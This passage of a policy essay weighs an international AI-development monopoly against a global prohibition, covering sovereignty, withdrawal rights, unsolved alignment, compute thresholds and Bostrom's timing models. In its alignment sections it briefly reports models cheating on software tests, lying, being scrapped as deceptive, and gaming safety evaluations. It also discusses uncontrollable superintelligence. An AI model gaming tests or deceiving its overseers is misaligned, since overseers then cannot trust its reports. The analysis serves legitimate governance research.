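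Kant's warning about universal monarchy would apply to an exclusive AI developer only if it became a world government. He expected such a monarchy to fail, partly because it could not enforce its laws effectively over so large an area. That may have been too optimistic, because AI systems might enforce the laws for it, and a despotism that relied on them might never collapse.

Pettit belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which goes back to ancient Rome. On this view, people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will. A kind despot who leaves everyone alone still dominates them, because the despot could start interfering at any time. In an earlier chapter, *Legitimate International Institutions*, Pettit argued that international agencies can dominate states just as states can dominate individuals. Dominating a state would also harm its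 citizens, since voters cannot fully control a government that has to please an outside power.

Pettit suggests a test for whether countries are free in their dealings with one another: their representatives can speak frankly, without anyone having to plead or being entitled to speak as a master. An organisation with a decisive strategic advantage would fail this test even if it never abused its position.

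But Pettit would protect only the "sovereign liberties", choices that all peoples can exercise together without harming one another. These do not include unilaterally emptying the seas of fish or contributing to harmful climate change. By this standard, a government has no sovereign liberty to carry out a training run that could endanger other countries. This is probably the best philosophical reply to the sovereignty objection, but it supports a rule that applies to every government more clearly than it supports a monopoly. A rule that lets some governments build frontier AI through an organisation they control, while barring others from building it at all, needs a further defence.

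Ronzoni (2017), in *Republicanism and Global Institutions*, explains why republicanism does not lead to a simple conclusion. Republicans want to avoid excessive concentrations of power, bring informal power under institutional control, and keep citizens active and vigilant. These aims conflict when applied to AI, because a treaty organisation could restrain private companies that now answer to very few people, but it would also concentrate power and be hard for ordinary citizens to watch.

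That difficulty is one reason many republicans regard a global republic as a contradiction in terms, as Ronzoni reports in her later article. Others would accept one if it were highly decentralised. Tóth (2025), in *Why Civic Republicanism Remains a Statist Theory*, thinks republicans tend to favour existing states because they have traditionally believed that free institutions depend on patriotic citizens. Pettit assumes that states will continue, but leaves open whether a world state might serve his ideal better. Ronzoni wants international institutions strong enough to protect states from domination without taking over their sovereign powers. An inspectorate fits this description more easily than an exclusive developer.

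Countries that reject an international authority could still end up under one. If Forethought is right about how a lead in AI could grow, a national project might become a world government without other countries' consent. Those countries would then have lost more control than if they had joined a monopoly early and bargained over its rules.

### What a time limit changes

A time limit reduces what countries give up by joining. It doesn't answer the objection of a country that never signed, because that country has no more duty to obey a fifteen-year ban than a permanent one.

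A fixed term also makes a monopoly more like a reversible experiment, provided that members can still undo it when the term ends. Ronzoni makes a modest case for changing global institutions in small steps, because people can treat each step as such an experiment.

The bridge powers have particular reason to doubt that they could compete again after the monopoly ended. Abecassis and colleagues believe that joint frontier development is affordable for them now but may not be for latecomers. Their projection assumes that the cost of the leading training run grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, which would raise it about eighty-fold if the trend continued for five years. A monopoly that slowed development might also slow this growth, but engineers would still move to other work and national economies would adapt to the organisation's models. A country could regain its legal right to compete but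 be more dependent than when it signed. This is a further reason to keep national teams and computing centres working during the term.

Unequal control is easier to accept for a limited time. A weaker member might tolerate a small share of the votes if stronger members needed its support to renew the arrangement in year fifteen.

Of the sovereignty objections, a time limit answers the fear of a world authority least well. If an organisation with a fifteen-year term gains a decisive advantage in year eight, its members will rely on its goodwill for the remaining seven years, which is domination in Pettit's sense even if the organisation chooses to close on schedule.

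Pettit's idea of sovereign liberties also suggests that the treaty should not set a fixed date for the ban to end. If the ban is legitimate because independent development endangers other peoples, it should last as long as the danger does. Under a fifteen-year ban, a government that could build frontier AI safely in year six could fairly object to waiting, and other countries could fairly object if the ban expired while the danger remained.

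### The right to leave

A right of withdrawal protects a member's sovereignty more directly than an expiry date, because the member can use it without waiting for everyone else. It also weakens the monopoly, since any country with enough chips and engineers could leave and become a rival. The size of both effects depends on the terms of withdrawal.

| Right to leave | Effect on a member's sovereignty | Effect on exclusivity |
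|---|---|---|
| None | It needs the others' agreement to get out | Strongest, at least on paper |
| After extraordinary events, surrendering large chip clusters | It regains the legal right to build but not the means | Nearly as strong |
| At fixed review dates, keeping its chips | It can reconsider every few years | Secure between dates, doubtful at each one |
| At any time on a year's notice, keeping its chips | It can resume development if it has the resources | The others get a year's warning and then a competitor |

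When a country withdraws, the remaining members have warning equal to the notice period plus the time that country needs to rebuild. With a year's notice, a country that had dispersed its engineers and needed eighteen months after that to rebuild would give the others two and a half years to respond. If it had kept a team and a computing centre ready, they would have little more than a year. So the preparations that would make an expiry date meaningful also make withdrawal more dangerous.

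One departure could also set off others. If China gave notice, the United States would have to choose between trusting the organisation to stay ahead and restarting its own industry. It might prepare to leave as soon as it suspected that China was considering leaving, so weak commitment from a single major member could endanger the monopoly.

The right to withdraw is also worth far more to some members than to others. The United States could get better terms by threatening to leave, while Portugal, if it left, would end up buying its AI from the same organisation. Formally equal withdrawal rights would therefore increase the inequality that China and the Global South complain about. Smaller members could reduce it by agreeing to leave together, with a joint laboratory in reserve similar to the one Abecassis and colleagues propose.

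Requiring a departing state to surrender its chips would protect the organisation's monopoly, but it would revive much of the original sovereignty objection, since a government might reasonably doubt that its right to leave meant much. One compromise would make leaving easy in the first years, while the organisation's models were only slightly ahead of members' own, and harder as the models became more dangerous. But a member with doubts would then have good reason to leave just before the rules tightened.

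## If alignment is never solved

A treaty could end the monopoly when researchers solve alignment, rather than on a fixed date. The monopoly would then last as long as the main reason for it. But if alignment is never solved, the monopoly would become permanent even though no government had agreed to that.

MAGIC's laboratory would have to stop and wait if it could not prove its systems safe, and Hausenloy and colleagues put no limit on the wait. Without a breakthrough, the laboratory would hold an exclusive right that it could not use. It could still study safety, run the models it had already proved safe, and build narrow systems.

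Members might also disagree about what "solved" means. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, criticises MIRI for wanting a halt "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved", as if it could be solved once and for all. People want different things from AI, and what they want changes over time, partly because of AI itself. For example, years of living with AI systems might make people more willing to let them act on their own. A government that wanted to keep the monopoly could always argue that the standard for "solved" had changed.

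The condition could fail in four ways. Alignment may be impossible, or it may be possible but researchers never find a method. They may find a method but fail to convince sceptics that it works, or find one that works only up to some level of capability. The table shows the consequences of each of the developer's main options.

| Situation | Stop and hold | Build only narrow or capped systems | Proceed at an accepted risk | Dissolve the monopoly |
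|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | The hold never ends | The only safe source of benefits | Waiting does not improve the odds | Many developers face the same insoluble problem |
| Possible but not found | Gives researchers time | Makes the wait easier to bear | The risk depends on progress so far | The race restarts without a solution |
| Found but not provable | Loses benefits for little extra safety | Builds a record that sceptics can examine | Probably safe, but some members object | Competitors may not use the method |
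| Solved up to some level | Necessary only above that level | Safe if the cap is in the right place | Dangerous above that level | Reasonable only below that level |

### What researchers and laboratories think in 2026

Leading researchers disagree about how hard alignment is, but even the optimists say it remains unsolved. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote an essay in January called *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". He acknowledged that some early models trained heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, had behaved badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on software tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot.

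In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub, considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly argues that more capable models have been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) is much more pessimistic, and predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the outcome depends heavily on how hard people try. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he believes international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. That would be a large improvement, but many governments would still find the risk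 unacceptable.

This autumn OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reported this along with the doubts of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The episode shows that a leading laboratory still cannot reliably produce an aligned model, though its tests can catch some failures. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

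### Whether alignment is impossible

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the best-known case that people cannot fully control a superintelligence. He notes that computer scientists normally check whether a problem has a solution before they invest in finding one. Nobody has shown that people can control a superintelligence, even in principle. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he expects people to face it eventually. He concludes that they can make such a system safer but never completely safe, and argues that partial safety is not enough when human extinction is possible.

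Part of the mathematical support for this view comes from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what computer programs can determine about other programs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains it with a thought experiment. Suppose a checking program could inspect any AI and always predict correctly whether it would behave as intended. Someone could then build an AI that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that AI, so no perfect checker can exist.

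But Melo and colleagues do not conclude that alignment is impossible. The theorem rules out a checker that works on every possible AI, while engineers need to check only the ones they build. They could assemble a system from parts with proven properties, or add a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless one. But the filter would have to recognise unacceptable outputs reliably, and specifying how is a large part of the original problem. The guarantee also might not hold for an AI agent that runs in a loop, unless its designers forced it to stop after a limited number of steps.

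Yampolskiy quotes an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, that the claim that friendly AI is impossible covers every possible design, so one successful design would refute it. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that a solution exists but nobody will find it in time. In a later survey, *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) acknowledge that some impossibility theorems are too specific or rest on hidden assumptions that limit their use.

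Großmann accepts that researchers may solve alignment for narrow, well-defined tasks, but doubts that anyone can guarantee it in open-ended use. Even very rare failures matter at scale, because a system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion.

The theorems therefore show that no universal certificate of safety can exist, but not that every powerful AI must be dangerous. Yampolskiy's last step is also too strong. People already live with some risk of extinction, such as from nuclear war, so a treaty cannot sensibly require zero risk from AI. Alignment would be impossible in practice for the members of a monopoly if no method could ever reduce the risk to a level they would accept.

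If alignment is never solved, dissolving the monopoly would be the worst choice. Yampolskiy expects several superintelligences to be harder to make safe than one, and the new developers would also be racing. Members would have to either gamble on superintelligence at odds that would never improve or limit themselves permanently to narrow or capped systems. They would probably never know that alignment would never be solved, because fifty years of failure would fit both an impossible problem and one that takes sixty years to solve.

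### Possible but not found

A hold is most useful if alignment has a solution and researchers are still making progress towards it. The developer could spend the time on safety research and fund it by selling access to its existing models. Dissolving the monopoly would restart the race before alignment was solved.

The developer might use AI to speed up alignment research, as several companies hope to do. Scher and colleagues think this might work with enough caution, but they would not rely on it. The first systems able to do such research may be too weak to solve the hardest problems quickly, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The developer would also need to align the systems doing the research or get useful work out of systems it could not trust.

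Under MAGIC's present rule, members have no way to tell whether waiting is achieving anything, and the laboratory would keep waiting even if the risk hardly fell. The founders could add a review every few years to assess how much the estimated risk had fallen since the last one. If it had hardly fallen in a decade, members would have to decide whether to change their research methods, settle for capped systems or accept the remaining risk.

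### Found but not provable to sceptics

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI alignment. In any consistent formal system rich enough to describe an AGI, some true statements have no proof, so an AGI could be safe even though nobody could prove it within that system. The particular safety claims a treaty depends on may still be provable, however, and governments seldom ask for mathematical proof.

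Practical doubts would be harder to overcome. Großmann cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on texts describing how safety evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often in safety tests. A good score may therefore reflect what a model has learned about the test rather than how safe it is. A sceptical government could reasonably refuse to rely on such scores. A government that profited from the monopoly could raise the same objection in bad faith, and other governments might not be able to tell whether it was sincere.

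If the method works, holding back gives up the benefits of advanced AI for almost no gain in safety. Members who do not know whether it works face a harder choice. Before the research is finished, they could agree on what evidence would be good enough and let outside testers examine a series of slightly more capable systems. A majority could then proceed on that evidence even if a sceptic objected. A rule that requires proof or unanimity could let one determined sceptic keep the frontier closed indefinitely.

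Dissolving the monopoly would be risky even with a proven method, because competitors might not use one that slowed them down.

### Solved only up to some level

If Hubinger is right that current models are fairly well aligned and future ones may not be, the world is already close to this case. Members could raise the compute threshold to the highest level at which alignment methods work. The ban would shrink as the methods improved, but it might never disappear.

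That level is hard to find without crossing it. Hausenloy and colleagues note that some abilities of today's models become evident only after millions of people have used them, so the cap would need a wide safety margin. It would also have to account for how people combine models. Großmann describes a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues of models trained to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Organisations of several AI agents met business goals more effectively than single agents, but scored worse on ethics. A model that is safe alone may therefore not be safe as one of thousands working together.

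If members raised the cap anyway, they might have little idea how large a risk they were accepting. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds that catastrophic outcomes are possible in simple mathematical models even when researchers can enforce strong guarantees of alignment. It does not show that such outcomes are likely, and their likelihood matters most to a government deciding whether to proceed.

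### Why holding gets harder

While the developer waits, other people may learn to build the same systems with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^19 in ten years, a reduction by a factor of about 59,000. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates a gain of about sixfold a year, which would reduce the requirement to about 1.7 × 10^16 over the same period.

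A single H100 chip could train the model in under five hours at the slower rate of progress, and in about 17 seconds at the faster one. Neither trend is likely to continue smoothly for ten years. Both come from a period when well-funded laboratories could test new ideas in large training runs, and a ban on such runs would probably slow progress. But progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing requirement by a factor of about seven on its own.

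Inspectors would have trouble long before ten years had passed. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would prohibit training above 10^24 operations, monitor it above 10^22, and let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Those 16 chips would need about two years to reach the higher threshold but only a week to reach the lower one. At the threefold rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need 10^22 in a little over four years, so someone could train it in a week on unmonitored chips. At the sixfold rate, this would become possible in about two and a half years.

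The greater worry is systems well beyond today's. Suppose a dangerous system would need 10^28 operations now. That requirement would fall below the 10^24 limit in about eight years if it shrank threefold a year, or about five if it shrank sixfold. Lowering the limit to keep up would eventually mean monitoring consumer machines. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this, and think it would be wrong to try.

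A permanent hold therefore cannot rely on a compute threshold alone, and ending it becomes more dangerous over time. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that if hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may advance explosively once the pause ends. Continuing the hold and ending it could both become riskier for members than they were at the start.

### Restricting research

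Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict the research that makes thresholds obsolete. Their agreement would cover research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many sites, and the design and manufacture of more efficient AI chips. An international body would decide whether to ban each line of work or allow it under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

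Enforcement would involve monitoring people as well as machines. Governments would punish banned research, and American and Chinese officials could interview scientists who had once worked on it. Inspectors might track where those scientists worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. The longer the hold lasted, the more of them could learn to do the restricted work.

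Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Scientists would lose some freedom to publish, and governments would gain powers they could abuse. American law has a precedent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens produced it. The law's constitutionality is still unsettled. The government dropped a 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive* before the Supreme Court could rule.

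The restrictions could also delay the alignment solution needed to end the monopoly. Research into how models learn can make them both safer and more efficient, so officials would sometimes have to ban work that might help with alignment. An exclusive developer could still do that work in a secure laboratory, but fewer people would be working on it.

Members also could not expect research restrictions to work perfectly. A few researchers with ordinary computers might develop an entirely different kind of AI that needs little computing power, and intelligence agencies could easily miss them. The restrictions would give members more time, but probably not an unlimited amount.

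### Bostrom's case against waiting too long

If superintelligence could cure diseases and slow ageing, waiting for it also means that more people die. In the same paper, Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day. He considers only the interests of people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that with superintelligent medicine they could keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds and live about 1,400 more years.

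Suppose first that they must choose between launching immediately and never launching. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true if x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the assumed gain. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33%.

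Bostrom then lets people wait while safety improves. The risk starts at p₀ and falls by a constant fraction g each year, so it equals p₀e^(−rt) after t years, where r = −ln(1 − g). The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 afterwards. The delay that gives people the longest expected lives is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table applies his model to several cases.

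| Initial risk | No safety progress | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Launch now | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | Launch now | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | Launch now | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |
| 99% | Never launch | 36 years | 16 years | 4.9 years |

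Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. If alignment is impossible and the risk never falls, people should launch at once unless the risk is above 97%, in which case they should never launch. On these assumptions, an indefinite hold is almost always a mistake. If the risk instead fell by 10% a year, the same reasoning would justify the alarming gamble of launching while there was still about a 19% chance that everyone would die.

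The case against an indefinite hold is weaker if people care less about the distant future. Bostrom also considers a 3% annual discount rate, which counts a year of life less the later it comes. With that rate and no safety progress, never launching is the best choice in his model if the risk is above about 44%, compared with 97% without discounting. If life after a successful launch were twice as good, the cut-off would rise to about 72%. So a government that believed alignment was impossible and put the risk at 60% could reject or accept a permanent hold, depending on how it valued centuries of extra life.

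Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress just after developers first have a system ready to deploy, because they can then test that system and use it in their research. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and pausing there for a few months or years. MAGIC would stop much earlier if it lacked a proof, and so might never get this burst of progress. Scher and colleagues would answer that it is safer to stop before the dangerous system exists. Once developers have trained it, governments have to control its use as well as training.

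Narrow AI could make a long hold much less harmful. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that medicine would reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years, without superintelligence, a 50-year wait would add no more to their risk of death than a wait of less than ten years does now. MAGIC's plan to begin with narrow medical systems would therefore have value even if the laboratory never got any further. Until such treatments existed, old and sick people would have more to lose from a delay than young and healthy people.

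### Putting future generations first

Bostrom's paper leaves out everyone not yet born. If future people count as much as those alive today, a delay of decades matters much less than whether humanity survives. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it reduces existential risk.

Bostrom also summarises a 2021 model by Binder, which weighs the one-time risk of launching superintelligence against the other dangers that build up while people wait. Suppose that these other dangers, such as nuclear war, have a yearly chance h of destroying humanity, and that a successful launch would end them. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

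e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)).

With h at 0.1% a year and an initial AI risk of 50%, the best delay is about 38 years if safety work reduces the AI risk by 10% a year, compared with nine in Bostrom's model. If safety work reduces the risk by only 1% a year, the best delay is about 170 years, whereas Bostrom's model favours an immediate launch. On this view, members should tolerate a very long monopoly if research is making even slow progress.

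Even so, the formula does not support waiting forever. If alignment is impossible, r is zero, and launching immediately is best because each year of waiting only reduces the chance of survival. This result depends on the assumption that the other dangers will continue until a superintelligence ends them. Someone who thinks humanity could become safe without superintelligence should reject that assumption. If humanity had an 80% chance of surviving in the long run without superintelligence, and that future would be just as good, a permanent hold would be better whenever the risk of launching was above 20%. If that future were only half as good, the cut-off would rise to 60%.

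Both views therefore favour some waiting when the initial risk is high and research is reducing it, though they differ on how much. If alignment is impossible, neither view alone settles whether to keep waiting. People who care mainly about those alive today have to decide how much a very long life is worth, and people who put future generations first have to judge how well humanity would do without superintelligence. MAGIC's rule depends only on whether the laboratory has proved its systems safe, so it would keep the hold in place whatever either group concluded.

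Members might also keep extending a delay they had meant to be temporary. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The immediate danger of a launch may always feel more pressing than its later benefits, so each year's leaders could decide to wait a little longer. Competition would probably end these delays in an open market, but he thinks they could persist under an international body with wide discretion over timing.

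## One permitted developer or none: permanent monopoly against permanent prohibition

If MAGIC's laboratory stopped because it could not prove its next system safe, nobody would be building frontier AI. The monopoly would then differ from a prohibition mainly in that one organisation would still have the staff, chips and legal right to start again. Supporters of a monopoly think keeping such an organisation in reserve makes the world safer, while supporters of a prohibition think a catastrophe would most likely begin there.

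### The ban both regimes need

Both regimes have to restrict developers, and published plans for each use the same computing thresholds. Hausenloy and colleagues and Scher and colleagues both set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, though only Hausenloy and colleagues' plan, MAGIC, exempts a laboratory. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes a cap for everyone at 10^27 FLOP. Forethought's monopoly begins at the same level. Aguirre's cap counts all the computing that goes into a model's output. He also proposes limiting running models to 10^20 operations a second, which is about what 100,000 H100 chips can do.

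Governments would therefore need similar chip registers, inspections and export controls under either regime, and would face the same objection to them. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent tyranny. A monopoly would need the same institutions and would also give one organisation the best AI.

How intrusive enforcement has to be depends more on the limit than on whether anyone is exempt. Aguirre thinks ordinary law and security features built into chips could provide most of the enforcement, because so few companies make AI chips. For example, a monitoring station could send a chip a coded message and time the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres away. Scher and colleagues, whose limit is a thousand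 times lower, want inspectors inside data centres and intelligence agencies searching for unregistered chips.

### What Aguirre would forbid, and why

Aguirre defines full AGI as a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable humans. Many useful systems have only one or two of these properties. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human but can do nothing else, and a self-driving car acts by itself but only drives. Aguirre would close the "gates" to full AGI and superintelligence, and let companies build controllable systems short of full AGI, which he calls Tool AI.

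Aguirre intends the compute caps to stop superintelligence, but he admits that they are too blunt to stop AGI unless governments set them very low, so he relies on liability as well. Anyone who built a system with all three properties would have to pay for the harm it did even if a court found no negligence, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. Regulators would later add licences, and a developer seeking one for the most capable systems would have to give numerical safety guarantees before starting work.

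His central claim is that nobody could control a superintelligence, however careful its builders were. He compares the problem to that of a chief executive whose employees all work a hundred times as fast as their boss. A superintelligence would also understand far more than the person in charge, whom he likens to a fern trying to run General Motors. He also rejects the idea of using each generation of AI to align the next. In his analogy, the fern might recruit a first-grader, who writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the head of the company, who would still have no reason to care about ferns.

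The comparison shows how a chain of trust could fail, but not that it must. Developers have some influence, however imperfect, over a model's goals, whereas the schoolchildren have none over the executive's. Aguirre himself hopes that entirely different methods might one day produce a general intelligence with provable safety properties.

Aguirre also argues that no existing institution could house the project without inviting attack. He thinks a government that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would feel threatened, whether or not the rival could control it, and would try to steal or destroy the system. This is a strong argument against a national project or an international one that left out China, but a much weaker one against a consortium of all the countries capable of attacking it. He concedes in a note that people could perhaps create such an institution.

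### The objection to an exempt laboratory

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. "Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely", a page on the book's website, responds to advocates of a joint project that an international team of alchemists cannot turn lead into gold any better than one alchemist can. If nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, it makes no sense to exempt a laboratory from the compute cap just because several governments own it.

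One critic of MAGIC posed a dilemma about the threshold. If it is low enough that exceeding it is certainly safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If it is so high that nobody can be certain, exceeding it is unsafe for MAGIC too. The critic also thought a ban without exceptions would be easier to defend politically. People may accept that nobody can build something because it could kill everyone, but they are less likely to accept that it is too dangerous for them and safe for somebody else.

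Supporters of MAGIC have a precedent for exemptions. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* points out that governments ban some research on engineering lethal pathogens and confine the rest to high-security laboratories, while ordinary drug research continues under regulation. But pathogens have escaped from secure laboratories even though biologists know what a sealed suit or an air filter has to stop, and nobody knows what it would take to contain a superintelligence.

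The comparison works better for systems slightly beyond today's. Some tests and controls for those systems may work but be too slow or expensive for companies in a race, so a careful laboratory would be safer than its competitors. The objection is therefore convincing against a licence to build superintelligence now, but not against an exemption limited to systems for which known precautions work.

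Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a laboratory would respect such a limit. Its director might have to refuse thousands of research proposals over several decades, while talented people promised a cure for cancer if the organisation relaxed a little. They compare this with Chernobyl, where operators went ahead with a safety test after three failed attempts in earlier years, and with the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched after three delays. They suggest that people may not be able to tolerate more than about three postponements.

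Two disasters are poor evidence for such a rule. NASA had postponed the last shuttle flight before the Challenger disaster more than three times, and its crew came home safely. Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that they know less about institutions than about machine intelligence. Still, a laboratory gets its budget and prestige from building things, and its staff would probably have joined to build them. An outside body with the power to refuse each new model would help, but the governments that appointed its members would also want the cure for cancer, which would give them a reason to favor approval.

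### Benefits and the reason to stay

A permitted developer could offer its members benefits that a prohibition alone cannot. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes a "CERN for AI" that would pool the resources of many countries and companies in one civilian project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that a joint project could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one led by a single state or large technology company, and identifies access to advanced chips as a key reason to take part. Under Forethought's plan, even a non-member country that trained frontier models would lose its share of the benefits, including the right to trade in AI products.

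People disagree about how much the world would give up under a prohibition. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that the loss might be surprisingly small. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4. Aguirre also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models the size of GPT-4 could power twenty or thirty years of remarkable growth even if nobody trained anything larger. But Webb's estimate doesn't cover how much more people could do above the limit, and Aguirre accepts that slower progress against disease would be a real loss.

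A prohibition can also reward its members. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would offer member countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A monopoly's rewards, however, could keep growing as its models improved. Members would then have a better reason to stay, but also a reason to press the laboratory for more capable models than it could safely build.

### Who gains power

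A prohibition has a clear advantage over a monopoly, because nobody would control a superintelligence. Governments could still abuse their powers of enforcement, but Scher and colleagues think the present course is worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. David Wood likewise warns, in *The Oligarch Control Problem* (dw2, 2025), about the few people who will control AI even before it reaches AGI. He thinks their fear of one another would lead them to put their own security first, whatever their morals. An international board would be larger and more accountable than a handful of company owners, but it would still have the power that a prohibition is meant to keep from everyone.

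A prohibition would still leave power unequally distributed. Companies that already own models trained above MIRI's limit would keep an advantage that no newcomer could lawfully match, and most of these companies are American or Chinese. Other countries might reasonably ask for regulated prices or guaranteed access, much as they would under a monopoly.

### Recognising a violation

Under a prohibition, any training run above the limit breaks the rule, whoever conducts it. Under a monopoly, inspectors would also have to check whether a large run belonged to the permitted developer. This would be easy if the developer did all its work at one site, but harder under Forethought's plan, which involves scattered data centres and private contractors. A government or contractor could hide a secret project among the authorised ones. A rival's sudden improvement might also come from a leak rather than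 a forbidden training run.

The consultants of 1946 thought that a controller had to develop the technology itself, or it would not recognise new ways of making it. Scher and colleagues partly answer this concern. Under their proposal, inspectors would check that permitted medium-sized training runs used only methods on an approved list, and would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of banned research. Inspectors could see that a method was not on the list even if they had not invented it themselves.

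That would not help them find a hidden project, which would submit nothing for inspection. To know how small such a project could be, they would need their own researchers to look for more efficient training methods. These researchers could do much of the work in small experiments, because performance improves fairly predictably as computing power increases. They would also need to keep their results secret. If the Atomic Development Authority had found a better way to enrich uranium, a spy who stole the method would still have needed the uranium. Many people already have some AI chips, so a leaked method that needed a tenth as many would make the ban far harder to enforce.

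The old argument therefore supports a small, secretive research staff for detection, but not a frontier laboratory. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* goes further and urges campaigners to push for an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency instead of a joint laboratory.

The argument for a permitted developer is stronger for defence. The atomic agency can borrow specialists from countries that have built bombs, but under a lasting prohibition no country would have experience with AI systems above the limit. If a secret project built such a system, governments would have to guess how the system might attack them and how to stop it. A permitted developer could study these systems in advance and use them to repair software or prepare treatments. Scher and colleagues would not rely on such preparations because they expect at least one new technology, possibly biological weapons,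 to be too dangerous and too hard to defend against.

### Readiness against added risk

A violation may also be more likely under a monopoly than under a prohibition. The monopoly's laboratory would hold the most capable models in the world, and a thief could copy them without having to train anything, whereas under a prohibition a thief could steal nothing more capable than today's models.

A prohibition could also give governments more warning. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement leaves enough chips for a country to break out of it quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues rejected this option so that people could keep using existing AI. A monopoly could not adopt it because its laboratory would need those factories.

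The trade-off can be put as a formula. Let v be the yearly chance that somebody breaks the ban and builds a dangerous system, c the chance that this leads to catastrophe, and d the yearly chance that the permitted developer causes a catastrophe itself. With m for monopoly and p for prohibition, and treating these small risks as additive, the monopoly is safer when

v_m × c_m + d < v_p × c_p.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the chance of a violation is 1% a year under both regimes. Suppose also that a violation leads to catastrophe 50% of the time under a prohibition, but only 20% of the time under a monopoly, because a prepared developer can respond. The annual risk of catastrophe from violations is then 0.5% under the prohibition and 0.2% under the monopoly.

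| Yearly chance of a violation under the monopoly | Reason it might take this value | Highest yearly risk the developer could add |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Shared benefits discourage cheating | 0.4% |
| 1% | Benefits and theft cancel out | 0.3% |
| 2% | Thieves copy the laboratory's models | 0.1% |

A developer with a yearly risk of 0.2% would therefore be worth permitting in the first two cases but not the third. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the danger of building superintelligence with present methods far above any of these figures, so no amount of readiness could justify it. Under the formula, a monopoly is better than prohibition only if its laboratory keeps to systems it can probably control.

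### Prohibition for ever or until conditions are met

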